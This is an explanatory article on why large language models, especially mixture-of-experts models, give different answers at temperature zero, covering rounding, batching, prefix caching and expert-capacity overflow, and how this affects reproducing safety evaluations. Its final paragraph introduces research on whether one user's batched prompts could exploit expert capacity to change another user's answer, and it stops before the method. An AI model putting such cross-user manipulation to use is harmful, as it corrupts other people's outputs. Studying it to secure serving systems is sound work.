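# Nondeterministic mixture-of-experts inference and the reproducibility of safety evaluations

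## What happens inside a mixture-of-experts model, and what counts as reproducing an evaluation?

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network with many parallel sub-networks, called experts, only a few of which process any one piece of text. Several of the largest language models use this design. Companies run them on servers that handle many people's requests together, and under those conditions the same prompt can get different answers from run to run, even when the operator has switched off all deliberate randomness. This matters more to safety testers than to casual users. Testers send a model harmful or borderline requests, count how often it complies, and hope that anyone who repeats the test will get the same result, though it is not obvious what should count as the same.

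### From prompt to answer

Take the prompt "How do I open a locked door without the key?" Software cuts it into tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model reads and writes, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer a step known as attention brings in information from earlier tokens of the same request, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The probability that token *i* comes next is

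$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where *z* stands for the scores and *T* is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses. At temperature 1 the server draws the next token at random with these probabilities. As the temperature falls towards zero, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring token, and at temperature zero the server takes that token every time. This is greedy decoding.

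Suppose the two leading candidates for the first word of the reply are "I" (as in "I can't help with that"), with a score of 14.2, and "First" (as in "First, check the windows"), with a score of 14.1. The difference between the scores, called the logit gap, is 0.1. If all other candidates are very unlikely, sampling at temperature 1 produces "I" about 52% of the time. Greedy decoding always produces "I", provided the scores are the same on every run.

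The server adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process for the next one. Each additional token takes a full pass through all the layers, as Reiner Pope, who runs the chip startup MatX, explained in a lecture for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a reply that opens with "First" is unlikely to become a refusal.

Servers collect requests from different users into a batch and process them in one pass because this is cheaper. Pope estimates that serving without batching can cost up to a thousand times as much. A chip must fetch the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, from memory before it can compute anything, and in Pope's simplified model that fetch takes as long for one request as for hundreds. Only the computing and the fetching of each request's own stored context take longer as the batch grows. While the model generates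 replies, the batch holds one token from every active request at each step, as Abbasi, Shi and Kolouri (2026) describe in *BASE*, a method for faster serving. A safety tester who uses a public service, like any other user, can't control whose tokens share the batch.

### The mixture-of-experts layer

In an ordinary "dense" model, every token goes through the same feed-forward network in each layer. A mixture-of-experts layer has *N* such networks side by side, and a small learned component, the router, scores all of them for each token. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, note that the standard router is a single linear map, about as simple as a neural component gets. Under top-k routing the token goes to the *k* experts with the highest scores, and the layer's output is the sum of their outputs, weighted by the router:

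$$y = \sum_{i \in \mathrm{TopK}(s)} g_i \, E_i(x), \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in \mathrm{TopK}(s)} e^{s_j}}$$

Here *x* is the token's vector, *s* the router's scores, *E*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) the output of expert *i*, and *g*<sub>i</sub> that expert's weight. The weights of the chosen experts add up to one. The server does not run the other experts for this token.

An invented case with four experts and *k* = 2 shows the arithmetic. Let the router's scores be 2.00, 0.50, 1.40 and 1.39. Experts 1 and 3 win. Their weights are 0.6457 and 0.3543. Real outputs are vectors, but suppose for simplicity that expert 1 produces the number 10 and expert 3 the number 4. Then

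y = 0.6457 × 10 + 0.3543 × 4 = 7.87.

Expert 4 missed selection by 0.01. That difference, between the last expert chosen and the first one left out, is the router margin. If something nudges expert 3's score up by 0.02, the weights shift slightly and the output moves to 7.85. If the same nudge lands on expert 4, it displaces expert 3, and supposing that expert 4 produces −6, the output becomes

y = 0.6434 × 10 + 0.3566 × (−6) = 4.29.

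The size of that jump depends on my-choice numbers no real model has to respect, so the question is how different real experts are.

Abbasi and colleagues compared the outputs of experts that the router had chosen for the same token, in three open models of up to 30 billion parameters. The average cosine similarity, ignoring sign, was between 0.040 and 0.045, where 1 means that two outputs point the same way and 0 means that they are unrelated. Experts that the router picks together in these models are therefore poor substitutes for one another. The comparison did not include the next-ranked expert, which the router had not chosen.

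A swap of experts does not always change the next token, and it seems to matter most when the model is unsure. Yoon and colleagues took correct solutions that Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, had written to hard mathematics problems, and forced the model's last layer to use other sets of eight experts. For 79% of tokens, this made little difference. The usual experts gave the token that came next in the solution a probability of 99.6%, and the best of 32 alternative sets gave it 99.8%. For the 7% of tokens about which the model was least sure, the figures were 40.2% and 60.6%. Three other open mixture-of-experts models showed the same pattern, with gaps of 12 to 25 percentage points on their least certain tokens. However, picking the best of many alternatives exaggerates what an accidental swap would do, and results on mathematics tokens are weak evidence about refusals.

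### Why developers use the design

A mixture-of-experts model is attractive because it can hold far more parameters than it uses on any one token. Mixtral 8x7B, an early open example, has 47 billion parameters, of which about 13 billion are active per token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that Mixtral needs the computation of a 13-billion-parameter model but the memory of a 47-billion one. With eight experts per layer and two in use, those totals imply about 5.7 billion parameters for each expert, summed over the layers, and 1.7 billion that every token uses.

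Google DeepMind gives the same reason for the design in its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), which confirms that Gemini 3 Pro is a sparse mixture-of-experts model. The company's open Gemma 4 family includes both dense and mixture-of-experts versions. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 688 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active, and 256 experts per layer for the router to choose from. Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, is larger. Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026) announcement gives 2.8 trillion parameters and 16 active experts out of 896, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) puts the active parameters at 104 billion. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has the same design and about the same totals, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重*.

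Researchers can examine the internals of smaller models more easily, and Yoon and colleagues list the dimensions of four that they used. The table compares these four with Mixtral and Kimi K3.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Routed experts per layer | Chosen per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 896 | 16 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 13 billion | 8 | 2 |
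| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion | 128 | 8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 21 billion | 3.6 billion | 32 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 16 billion | 2.4 billion | 64 | 6, plus 2 always active |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 7 billion | 1.3 billion | 64 | 8 |

The savings shrink when many users share a server. Each token needs only a few experts, but different tokens need different ones, and the chips must fetch every expert needed by the batch. If 16 requests to Qwen3-30B-A3B each picked 8 of 128 experts evenly and independently, a layer would need about 82 experts at each step. Real choices overlap more or less than that. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes two other problems, irregular memory access and the risk that one popular expert delays the rest.

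In the formula, a token's experts and their outputs depend only on that token's vector, so another user's request cannot affect them. Actual servers round intermediate results, sometimes differently for different batches, so the other requests in a batch can change a token's output. Some servers also cap the number of tokens an expert may process, and some, to save time, let the whole batch influence the choice of experts.

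### A safety evaluation as a chain

A safety evaluation starts with a set of prompts. The model under test produces a response to each. A judge, who may be a person but is often another language model, gives each response a verdict, such as "refused" or "complied". The tester then combines the verdicts into an aggregate score. With *n* prompts, and a verdict *v*<sub>i</sub> of 1 for compliance and 0 for refusal, the usual aggregate is the share of compliant responses:

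$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i$$

When the prompts are adversarial, meaning that someone wrote them to get round the model's safeguards, this share is the attack success rate.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) safety report covers dangers ranging from chemical and biological weapons to cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind reported that automated evaluation results had changed from the previous model by 0.2% in multilingual safety and 3.1% in safety with images, but gave no margins of error. The developer wrote that "we expect variation in our automated safety evaluations results" and had people review the flagged responses, most of which were false alarms or minor. The review was a sensible check on how serious the failures were, but it doesn't show whether a second run would have changed the 0.2% figure.

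Results can vary at every step after the prompt. Moonshot's notes on its tests of Kimi K3, which measure capability rather than safety, describe several sources of variation. The company sampled at temperature 1, so the model's responses would differ between runs on any server. It used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge one benchmark, and a judge that is also a model running on a server may not give the same text the same verdict twice. For another benchmark, it replaced the official H100 chips with H20s. Moonshot averaged scores over three runs for that benchmark and for most of those with images.

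### Three standards of reproduction

Suppose a second tester repeats an evaluation with the same prompts and the same model. There are at least three things the tester could mean by a successful reproduction:

- **Identical text.** Every response matches the original, token for token.
- **The same verdict on each prompt.** The wording may differ, but whatever the judge labelled a refusal the first time is a refusal again.
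- **The same aggregate within a stated error.** Individual verdicts may change, as long as the overall score stays within a margin that the testers fixed beforehand.

If the judge is perfectly consistent, identical text guarantees identical verdicts, and therefore an identical aggregate. But different verdicts can produce the same aggregate, and different text can receive the same verdicts, as an example with six invented prompts shows.

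| Prompt | Text in the two runs | Verdict, first run | Verdict, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical | Refused | Refused |
| 2 | Different | Refused | Refused |
| 3 | Different | Complied | Complied |
| 4 | Identical | Refused | Refused |
| 5 | Different | Refused | Complied |
| 6 | Different | Complied | Refused |

Four of the six texts changed, so the second run fails the test of identical text. It also fails prompt by prompt, because prompts 5 and 6 are verdict flips, meaning their labels changed between the two runs. The aggregate result is the same, however, because the model complied with two of the six requests in both runs.

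In larger evaluations too, flips in opposite directions cancel out in the score. If *u* of *n* prompts go from refusal to compliance and *d* go the other way, the compliance rate changes by (*u* − *d*)/*n*. Suppose a model complies with 50 of 500 prompts in the first run, and in the second run 20 prompts flip to compliance and 14 flip to refusal. The compliance rate rises only from 10% to 11.2%, although 34 verdicts changed. The second run reproduces the first if the testers had stated an error of 2 percentage points, but not if they had stated 1 point.

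That margin should reflect how many verdicts flip between runs. The textbook 95% margin for a rate of 10% on 500 prompts is about 2.6 points, but it describes how much the rate might move with a fresh sample of prompts, while a rerun changes only the responses. If each of the 34 flips were equally likely to go either way, independently of the others, the typical shift would be √34/500, or about 1.2 points. To count the flips, testers have to run the evaluation more than once and keep the individual verdicts. The average also doesn't reflect how dangerous each response is, so it would be the same if one of the 20 newly answered prompts had asked for instructions to make a nerve agent.

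## Why can the same prompt get different answers at temperature zero?

Temperature zero removes random sampling, so if some refusals become answers in the second run of a safety test, the model's scores must have changed. They change because chips round their results, and the batch size affects where the rounding happens. This cause is common to dense and mixture-of-experts models, though most of the measurements come from dense models with 14 billion parameters or fewer.

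### Rounding depends on the order of addition

Language models commonly run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with a precision of between two and three decimal digits. Just above 1, the numbers that it can represent are about 0.0078 apart, and the chip has to round anything in between. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show what this does to the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1:

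$$(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 0.0043 + 1 \rightarrow 1.0078$$

$$(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 \rightarrow 1 + 0.0027 \rightarrow 1$$

In the first line, the two small numbers add up to more than half a step, so the total rounds up. In the second line, each is added to 1 separately and is lost to rounding because it is less than half a step. The exact answer is 1.0043. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result for these three numbers, but the order still changes the result for 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2.

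Almost every number inside a language model is the result of a much longer sum, often with thousands of terms. GPUs usually keep the running total in 32 bits and round to 16 only at the end, which makes the discrepancies smaller than in this example but does not eliminate them.

### How the batch sets the order

A kernel is a routine that runs on the GPU, such as one that multiplies two matrices. A GPU has many cores that work in parallel, more than a hundred on data-centre chips. When the batch is large, a kernel can assign whole sums to each core. When the batch is small, that would leave most cores idle, so a fast kernel splits each long sum across several cores and then adds their partial results together.

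With the same three numbers, a single core that starts with the 1 and adds the small numbers in turn gets 1, but the total is 1.0078 if the kernel gives the 1 to one core and both small numbers to another. The request and the model are the same in both cases, and only the number of other requests has changed.

*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that serving software uses the batch to choose not only how to split sums, but also how wide to make the blocks in which it computes attention and how several GPUs add up their shares of a result. For a mixture-of-experts layer, the software looks up the kernel's settings by the number of tokens in the batch. Not all of these choices affect the result. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the 18 tuned settings for the expert layers gave bit-for-bit identical results, so any differences in that model's output had to start in the parts that dense models also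 have. In a test with narrower attention heads, two block widths gave different values for 31 of 32 token log-probabilities.

The property that ordinary servers lack is batch invariance. In a slightly simplified version of the notation that Xin and colleagues use, the output for a prompt *x* is

$$y = F(x;\, M,\, D;\, B)$$

where *M* is the model, *D* is the serving stack (software, precision, hardware and settings) and *B* is everything that depends on other traffic. A server is batch-invariant if *F* has the same value, to the last bit, for every possible *B*.

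### The case against blaming the threads

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He for Thinking Machines Lab, argues that a popular explanation of this variation is mostly wrong. According to that explanation, a GPU runs thousands of threads in parallel and performs additions in the order the threads finish, which is unpredictable. Yuan and colleagues explain the variation this way, as do Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Reproducibility*.

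If a GPU multiplies the same two matrices a thousand times, it gets identical bits every time, even though its threads run in parallel. The order in which they finish matters only if the cores add their results directly to a shared total as they finish, an operation called an atomic add. The kernels that compute a model's next token typically avoid atomic adds by keeping each sum on one core or combining the parts in a fixed order. A server that receives the same set of requests and processes them in the same batches will therefore return the same answers. But each user sends only a few of those requests and can't see or control the rest. The answers look random to the user because traffic determines the batch size, which determines the order of addition.

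Both accounts begin with rounding, but they lead to different predictions. If threads were to blame, a tester with a private machine and a fixed batch would still see answers vary. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, checked this using unmodified versions of two widely used open-source programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers. The tests covered models from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families, several of which include mixture-of-experts models. Once the hardware, software, number format and batch size were fixed, repeated runs matched bit for bit, except in some models with weights compressed to integers. Cankaya traced that variation to a kernel that uses atomic adds, so threads explain the variation in a few kernels but not in the usual case. In all of these experiments, the number of other requests in the batch mattered,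 but their contents did not.

The main test in the Thinking Machines Lab post used a large mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-235B-A22B. The lab gave it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different texts, all with the same first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 completions put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The most common text appeared only 78 times, so the 992 must have diverged from each other later. When the lab switched to kernels that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

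The test isolates the cause because only the kernels changed, while the model, the prompt and the decoding rule stayed the same. It also suggests that in this setup the mixture-of-experts design added no variation of its own, apart from any that rounding differences might cause by changing the outcome of a near-tie in the router. Because the test used only one harmless prompt, it can't establish how often answers vary in general.

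### From a rounding difference to another text

Most rounding differences don't change the text. They do so only when the two leading candidates for the next token are so close that a tiny difference reverses their order. Yuan and colleagues recorded one such reversal. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The logit gap went from about 0.125 in favor of "know" to almost zero in favor of "have".

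Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how small the gap has to be for the leading candidate to change. They ran ordinary text through Qwen2.5-0.5B, a dense model with 0.5 billion parameters, first alone and then in a batch of 32, and compared the leading candidate at 32,640 positions. It changed at 62 positions, all of which had a logit gap below 0.05, although only 4.3% of the positions compared had a gap that small. When they repeated the unbatched run, nothing changed, as the Thinking Machines Lab account predicts.

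That test used FP16, a 16-bit format with three more bits of precision than bfloat16. A separate comparison on an Nvidia L4 GPU used the same model in three formats.

| Format | Bits of precision | Smallest non-zero change in the logit gap | Standard deviation of the change | Tokens changed, of 32,640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 7 | 0.0625 | 0.084 | 320 |
| FP16 | 10 | 0.0078 | 0.011 | 45 |
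| FP32 | 23 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0 |

The smallest change is 8 times larger in bfloat16 than in FP16, and 8,192 times larger in FP16 than in FP32. These ratios are exactly 2³ and 2¹³, as expected from the formats' differences in precision. In both 16-bit formats, about half of all positions showed no change because the underlying error was too small to reach the next representable number.

If a reply could open with either "I can't help" or "First", a gap of 0.1 between them would probably be enough to keep the choice from changing in FP16, at least on this small model, but it would not be enough in bfloat16. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty fine-tuned the instruction-following version on mathematics problems and ran it in bfloat16, at least half of the tokens that changed had gaps of 0.125 or more, and the largest gap was 0.5.

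Fu and colleagues looked at probabilities instead of chosen tokens, using four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on four types of chip, with 50 runs per configuration. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The formula for turning scores into probabilities explains this. With only two candidates and a gap of *g*, the leader's probability is

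$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g}}, \qquad \Delta p \approx p\,(1-p)\,\Delta g$$

so a change of 0.1 in the gap moves a probability of 50% by 2.5 percentage points, but a probability of 99% by only 0.1 points. About 90% of the probabilities that they tracked varied by less than 0.01%. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because they tracked the top ten candidates at each step and most of those have almost no chance of selection anyway.

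The variation was about the same size for all four models and all four chips, and for versions of Google's Gemma 3 from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. If this holds more widely, some models give less stable answers because their top choices for the next token are more often nearly tied or because they write longer answers, not because their arithmetic is noisier. Raising the temperature doesn't avoid the problem, because the server then samples from probabilities that have shifted.

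A single changed token can change the rest of the reply. In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) compared batched runs of five dense models with a fixed reference. At steps where the two outputs had matched so far, the next token differed 0.3% to 1.3% of the time. For the four ordinary instruction-following models, the replacement was always one of the three most likely tokens. For the fifth, a model trained to reason at length, the replacement sometimes ranked much lower.

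Yuan and colleagues describe rounding errors as accumulating over a long chain of reasoning until the text diverges. The measurements by Chu and colleagues point to something more abrupt. Up to the first changed token, the model's stored intermediate results stayed at a small and steady distance from the reference. At that token the distance jumped at least twelvefold. Long answers diverge more often, on this evidence, because they contain more close calls. If each token has a probability *p* of changing, the chance that a reply of *n* tokens changes somewhere is

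$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's fine-tuned model changed about 0.66% of tokens, and its answers averaged 119 tokens. The formula predicts that 54% of answers will differ, and they observed 53.8%. The match is this close partly by luck, since the formula treats every token as equally likely to change. Even at a rate of 0.3%, a 1,000-token answer would have a 95% chance of changing.

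Few of these changes affect whether an answer is right. In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) gave a dense 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 3,380 questions on mathematics, general knowledge and programming, then sent the same questions in a different order. The new order changed the wording of 29% of the answers but the grades of only 1.72%. Up to 6.3% of grades changed on a set of hard mathematics problems with long solutions, compared with about 0.4% on general-knowledge questions. On one problem, the two answers matched for the first 46% of their length. Then one added an extra word while restating a sentence, and it ended with 13 instead of the correct 26.

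Such changes can shift the total score substantially on a small test. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In bfloat16, its accuracy on a 30-problem mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, or nearly three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was only 1.04 points, even though more than 90% of the outputs diverged. In FP32, only 2.2% of the outputs on that larger set diverged, but they found that full FP32 doubles both memory use and running time.

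### Shapes at which the variation disappears

A test can miss the effect of batching at some text lengths and batch sizes. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty repeated their bfloat16 test with texts of different lengths. With 256 tokens, batching changed the logit gap at about 54% of positions. With 512 tokens, it changed none in batches of 8, 16 or 32. With 384 tokens, it changed about 54% in batches of 8 and 16, but none in batches of 32. Presumably the kernel library adds numbers in the same order for some combinations of length and batch size.

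Cankaya saw similar patterns on other models. Batch size made no difference when the server was reading a prompt of more than about 4,000 tokens. During generation, neighbouring batch sizes such as 4 and 5 sometimes gave identical results. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a small example with the dense model Qwen3-8B. The answer from a batch of 8 diverged from the single-request answer at token 58, while batches of 32 and 128 reproduced the single-request answer exactly.

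Getting the same text twice from each prompt doesn't show that a server is deterministic, because the test may have used only combinations of length and batch size that give repeatable output. The test would have to cover the lengths and batch sizes that occur in actual use. A published rate of token changes is also hard to interpret if the lengths and batch sizes aren't reported.

### Prefix caching, a second hidden input

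A server can give different answers to the same request even when it processes that request alone. Many requests start with the same text, such as instructions or the earlier turns of a conversation. To avoid repeating work, servers store the intermediate results that attention needs for that text and reuse them, which is called prefix caching. The stored results are meant to be equivalent to fresh ones, but reusing them changes how the sums are grouped. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a kernel that processes tokens in blocks of 32. It needs four blocks for 128 new tokens, but if 80 of them are already cached and the kernel handles the other 48 separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the rest.

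In *Same Request, Different Answer*, Patodiya (2026) measured the effect of caching on dense models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models worked as agents on 80 tasks of about ten requests each, and the server handled one request at a time so that no other request could interfere. With caching off, repeated runs matched in every token. In llama.cpp, a program for running models on modest hardware, turning caching on changed the course of 36.2% of the tasks for Qwen2.5-7B with 16-bit weights and 75.0% with 4-bit weights. Averaged over ten random task orders, the figures were 37.4% and 82.5%. In vLLM, with 16-bit weights, caching changed the course of 62.5% of the tasks for Qwen2.5-7B and 53.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

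These rates are high partly because one different token anywhere in a task counts as a change, and partly because each task involves a chain of requests. On single mathematics questions, caching changed only 3.5% of the 16-bit model's answers. Compression increased the share of changed tasks mainly through the kernels that handle compressed weights. When Patodiya expanded the four-bit weights back to 16 bits and ran them through the ordinary kernels, the share fell to 33.4%.

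Caching did not make the models detectably worse. Across 1,300 comparisons on mathematics questions, 20 answers switched between right and wrong, of which 13 were right only with caching and 7 only without it. The net gain of 0.46 percentage points was well within the margin of error. The agent tasks can't show whether caching hurts performance, because the models failed most of them with or without it. In Rane's larger test, caching changed 1.62% of grades but likewise had little effect on overall accuracy, moving it by 0.02 percentage points. With batch-invariant kernels, caching changed none of the 3,380 texts, which is good evidence that it affects outputs only by changing the order of addition.

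The cache's contents depend on what the server did earlier, so one test run can affect the next. When Patodiya restarted vLLM before each run with caching on, all 80 tasks gave the same results in both runs. When both runs used the same server process, between 7 and 22 of the 80 changed.

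## What happens to a token when its expert is full?

Rounding affects both dense and mixture-of-experts models, but mixture-of-experts models can also vary because of limits on their experts. If the server limits how many tokens an expert may process in one pass, a token sent to a full expert is processed without that expert. Whether the expert is full depends on where the router sent tokens from other users' requests. Most of the evidence on this comes from papers in which developers describe their own designs. The main experiment used Mixtral 8x7B, which doesn't normally have such a limit, so the researchers had to add one.

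### Why experts had a fixed capacity

Without intervention, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Those experts build up long queues, while the others sit idle and learn little. To address this, *GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) added a penalty for uneven routing during training and a hard limit on the number of tokens per expert, called expert capacity. It used both to train a translation model with 600 billion parameters on 2,048 TPUs, Google's AI chips. The limit is needed because the penalty evens out the load only on average, not in every batch.

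The limit also suited the hardware. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, explain that TPUs need to know the size of every array before a program runs. The router makes its choices only while the program is running, so nobody can say in advance how many tokens each expert will get. The way round this is to give every expert a buffer with the same number of slots, leave spare slots empty and turn away any tokens that don't fit. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, give the size of the buffer for a router that picks *k* experts per token:

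$$\text{expert capacity} = \frac{\text{tokens in the batch} \times k \times \text{capacity factor}}{\text{number of experts}}$$

The result is rounded to a whole number. A capacity factor of 1 provides exactly enough slots if the router spreads the tokens evenly. A higher factor leaves room for uneven routing, but the chip uses memory and computation on empty slots. In a test by Fedus and colleagues, a model with 128 experts per layer processed 1,000 training examples per second at a factor of 1, 910 at 1.25 and 860 at 2. It predicted text almost equally well at all three settings, so a low factor seemed the better choice.

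### Overflow, step by step

In GShard, each token goes to at most two experts. The software counts the tokens assigned to each expert. It first goes through the tokens in order and assigns each one to its first-choice expert, unless that expert is already at capacity. It then goes through the tokens again and assigns each one to its second choice if that expert still has room.

A token early in the batch is therefore less likely than a late one to find its expert full, though this can still happen. Hayes and colleagues point out that the first choices of later requests take precedence over the second choices of earlier ones. To save slots, GShard also skipped some second choices at random, more often when the router had given them little weight.

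Dropping a token does not delete it from the prompt. In a language model, the output of each expert layer is added to the token's vector instead of replacing it, through what is known as a residual connection. With a capacity limit, the vector that leaves the layer is

$$x' = x + \sum_{i \in \mathrm{TopK}(s)} a_i \, g_i \, E_i(x)$$

where *a*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the token got a slot with expert *i* and 0 if it did not. The other symbols are the same as before.

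In the earlier example with two experts per token, experts 1 and 3 produced a weighted sum of 7.87. If expert 3 is full, only expert 1's share of 6.46 is left, because GShard doesn't reassign expert 3's weight to expert 1. If both are full, the sum is zero and the token's vector moves on to the next layer unchanged. Later layers process the token as usual, but they start from a different vector than they would have if both experts had had room.

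### The same prompt in two batches

Suppose a batch holds one token from each of eight requests. The layer has four experts, the router picks one expert per token (*k* = 1), and the capacity factor is 1, so each expert has 8 × 1 × 1 / 4 = 2 slots. The router picks expert 2 for the token from the sixth request in line. The table shows two batches that differ only in the other seven requests.

| Place in line | Expert chosen, batch A | Gets a slot? | Expert chosen, batch B | Gets a slot at factor 1? | Gets a slot at factor 1.5? |
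|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | Yes | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 4 | Yes | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| **6 (same request)** | **2** | **Yes** | **2** | **No** | **Yes** |
| 7 | 3 | Yes | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | 4 | Yes | 2 | No | No |

In batch A, only one earlier token has gone to expert 2, so the sixth token takes the second slot. In batch B, the first and third tokens have already filled both slots, so expert 2 doesn't process the sixth token. Experts 3 and 4 each have an empty slot in batch B, but the router didn't assign this token to them. If the token's vector is the number 5 and expert 2 would add 3, the layer outputs 8 in batch A and 5 in batch B.

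Raising the capacity factor to 1.5 gives each expert three slots. The sixth token then keeps its expert in both batches, and only the eighth token in batch B is left without one. Overflow is impossible only if each expert has a slot for every token in the batch, which requires a capacity factor equal to the number of experts divided by *k*. Here that is 4, or 32 slots for eight tokens, which removes most of the saving from using a few experts at a time.

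A chip with perfect arithmetic would still produce 8 in one batch and 5 in the other, because the difference doesn't come from rounding. Batch-invariant kernels wouldn't remove it, since they only keep the order of addition constant. The experiments so far found that rounding effects depended only on the number of other requests, but with a capacity limit, the contents of those requests matter too.

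Small batches make overflow more likely. If the router chose among the four experts evenly and independently, a capacity factor of 1 would cause about 23% of tokens to overflow in a batch of 8, but only about 0.8% in a batch of 8,000. At a factor of 1.5, about 7% would overflow in the smaller batch and practically none in the larger one. Lepikhin and colleagues designed their limit for training batches with millions of tokens, so a factor that is harmless in training could cause many more drops on a server with a few dozen users.

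Fedus and colleagues typically saw fewer than 1% of tokens dropped. A token's chance of being dropped at least once grows with the number of expert layers it passes through. If each layer independently dropped 1% of tokens, a token passing through 30 layers would have a 26% chance of losing an expert in at least one. Many of those losses would leave the next word unchanged.

Real traffic can also be much less even than in these calculations. Li, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *CIPHER-MoE*, ran text from a specialized field through the 284-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and found that 10% of the experts received more than 88% of the work. With a capacity factor of 1, those experts would have only 10% of the slots, so at least 78% of the assignments would overflow. A safety evaluation that sends hundreds of similar prompts at once may also load the experts unevenly, in which case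 its prompts would compete with one another for slots.

### Deterministic only as a batch

Other users' tokens matter only if they compete for the same slots. GShard divides a batch into groups and gives each group its own share of every expert's capacity, so a token competes only within its group. If each group held tokens from a single request, other users' tokens could not affect the result. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues, 2023) says that when groups mix requests, the model is deterministic for a whole batch but not for each request within it. Running the same batch again in the same order gives the same results, but a request may get a different result in another batch.

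Developers still have reasons to mix requests. Puigcerver and colleagues note that larger groups usually perform better because the router has more freedom, although they require more computation. Each request also contributes only one token at a time while a model generates replies, so a group with a single request would contain only one token.

Soft MoE gives each expert weighted averages of all the tokens in one input, so every slot is filled and no token is dropped. It was developed for image recognition, where the whole input is available from the start. It is hard to see how to use it unchanged for generating text, because the model has to process the earlier tokens before the later ones exist.

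### Did this explain GPT-4?

In August 2023, the programmer Sherman Chann proposed that this was why GPT-4 gave different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero. Chann's blog post, *Non-determinism in GPT-4 is caused by Sparse MoE*, quotes the Soft MoE paper's remark about determinism. It assumes that a dense model should be deterministic at temperature zero, and it includes a small test in which GPT-4 produced more distinct answers than OpenAI's older models. GPT-4 was by then widely thought to be a mixture-of-experts model. *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023) had described it as one the month before, while noting that OpenAI was keeping the architecture closed. If GPT-4's experts had a capacity limit and OpenAI batched different users' requests together, competition for slots would make its answers vary.

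An earlier reply in *A question on determinism*, an OpenAI forum thread that Chann's post links to, attributed the variation to rounding on GPUs. This explanation was simpler, but it left open why the rounding should differ from one run to the next.

Later evidence has weakened Chann's argument. Its starting assumption was wrong, since dense models also vary at temperature zero when the batch size changes. Thinking Machines Lab later removed all the variation in a test of a large mixture-of-experts model by using batch-invariant kernels, which should not have worked if the server had been dropping tokens. The test's 1,000 requests all had the same prompt, so the router would have sent their tokens to the same experts, which is about the worst case for a capacity limit. The server presumably had no limit, or one too high to cause any tokens to be dropped.

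Chann correctly recognized that other people's requests are a hidden input to the model, which the forum reply had missed. However, variation at temperature zero is not by itself evidence of dropped tokens, because rounding alone can produce it. The comparison with OpenAI's older models is also inconclusive, because GPT-4 may have more often had candidate tokens with nearly equal probabilities.

This evidence doesn't rule out a capacity limit in GPT-4. A test for one would keep the number of tokens in the batch fixed and change only the content of the other requests. If the answer changed, rounding due to batch size could not be the cause. Running this test requires control of the server, which outside testers of GPT-4 never had. A capacity limit could still explain GPT-4's nondeterminism, but there is no longer much reason to prefer that explanation.

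### What a neighbour's tokens can do

Hayes and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether someone could exploit a capacity limit to change another user's answer. They used the base version of Mixtral 8x7B with a batch of eight 12-token prompts, and added a limit of 38 tokens per expert, a capacity factor of about 1.6.

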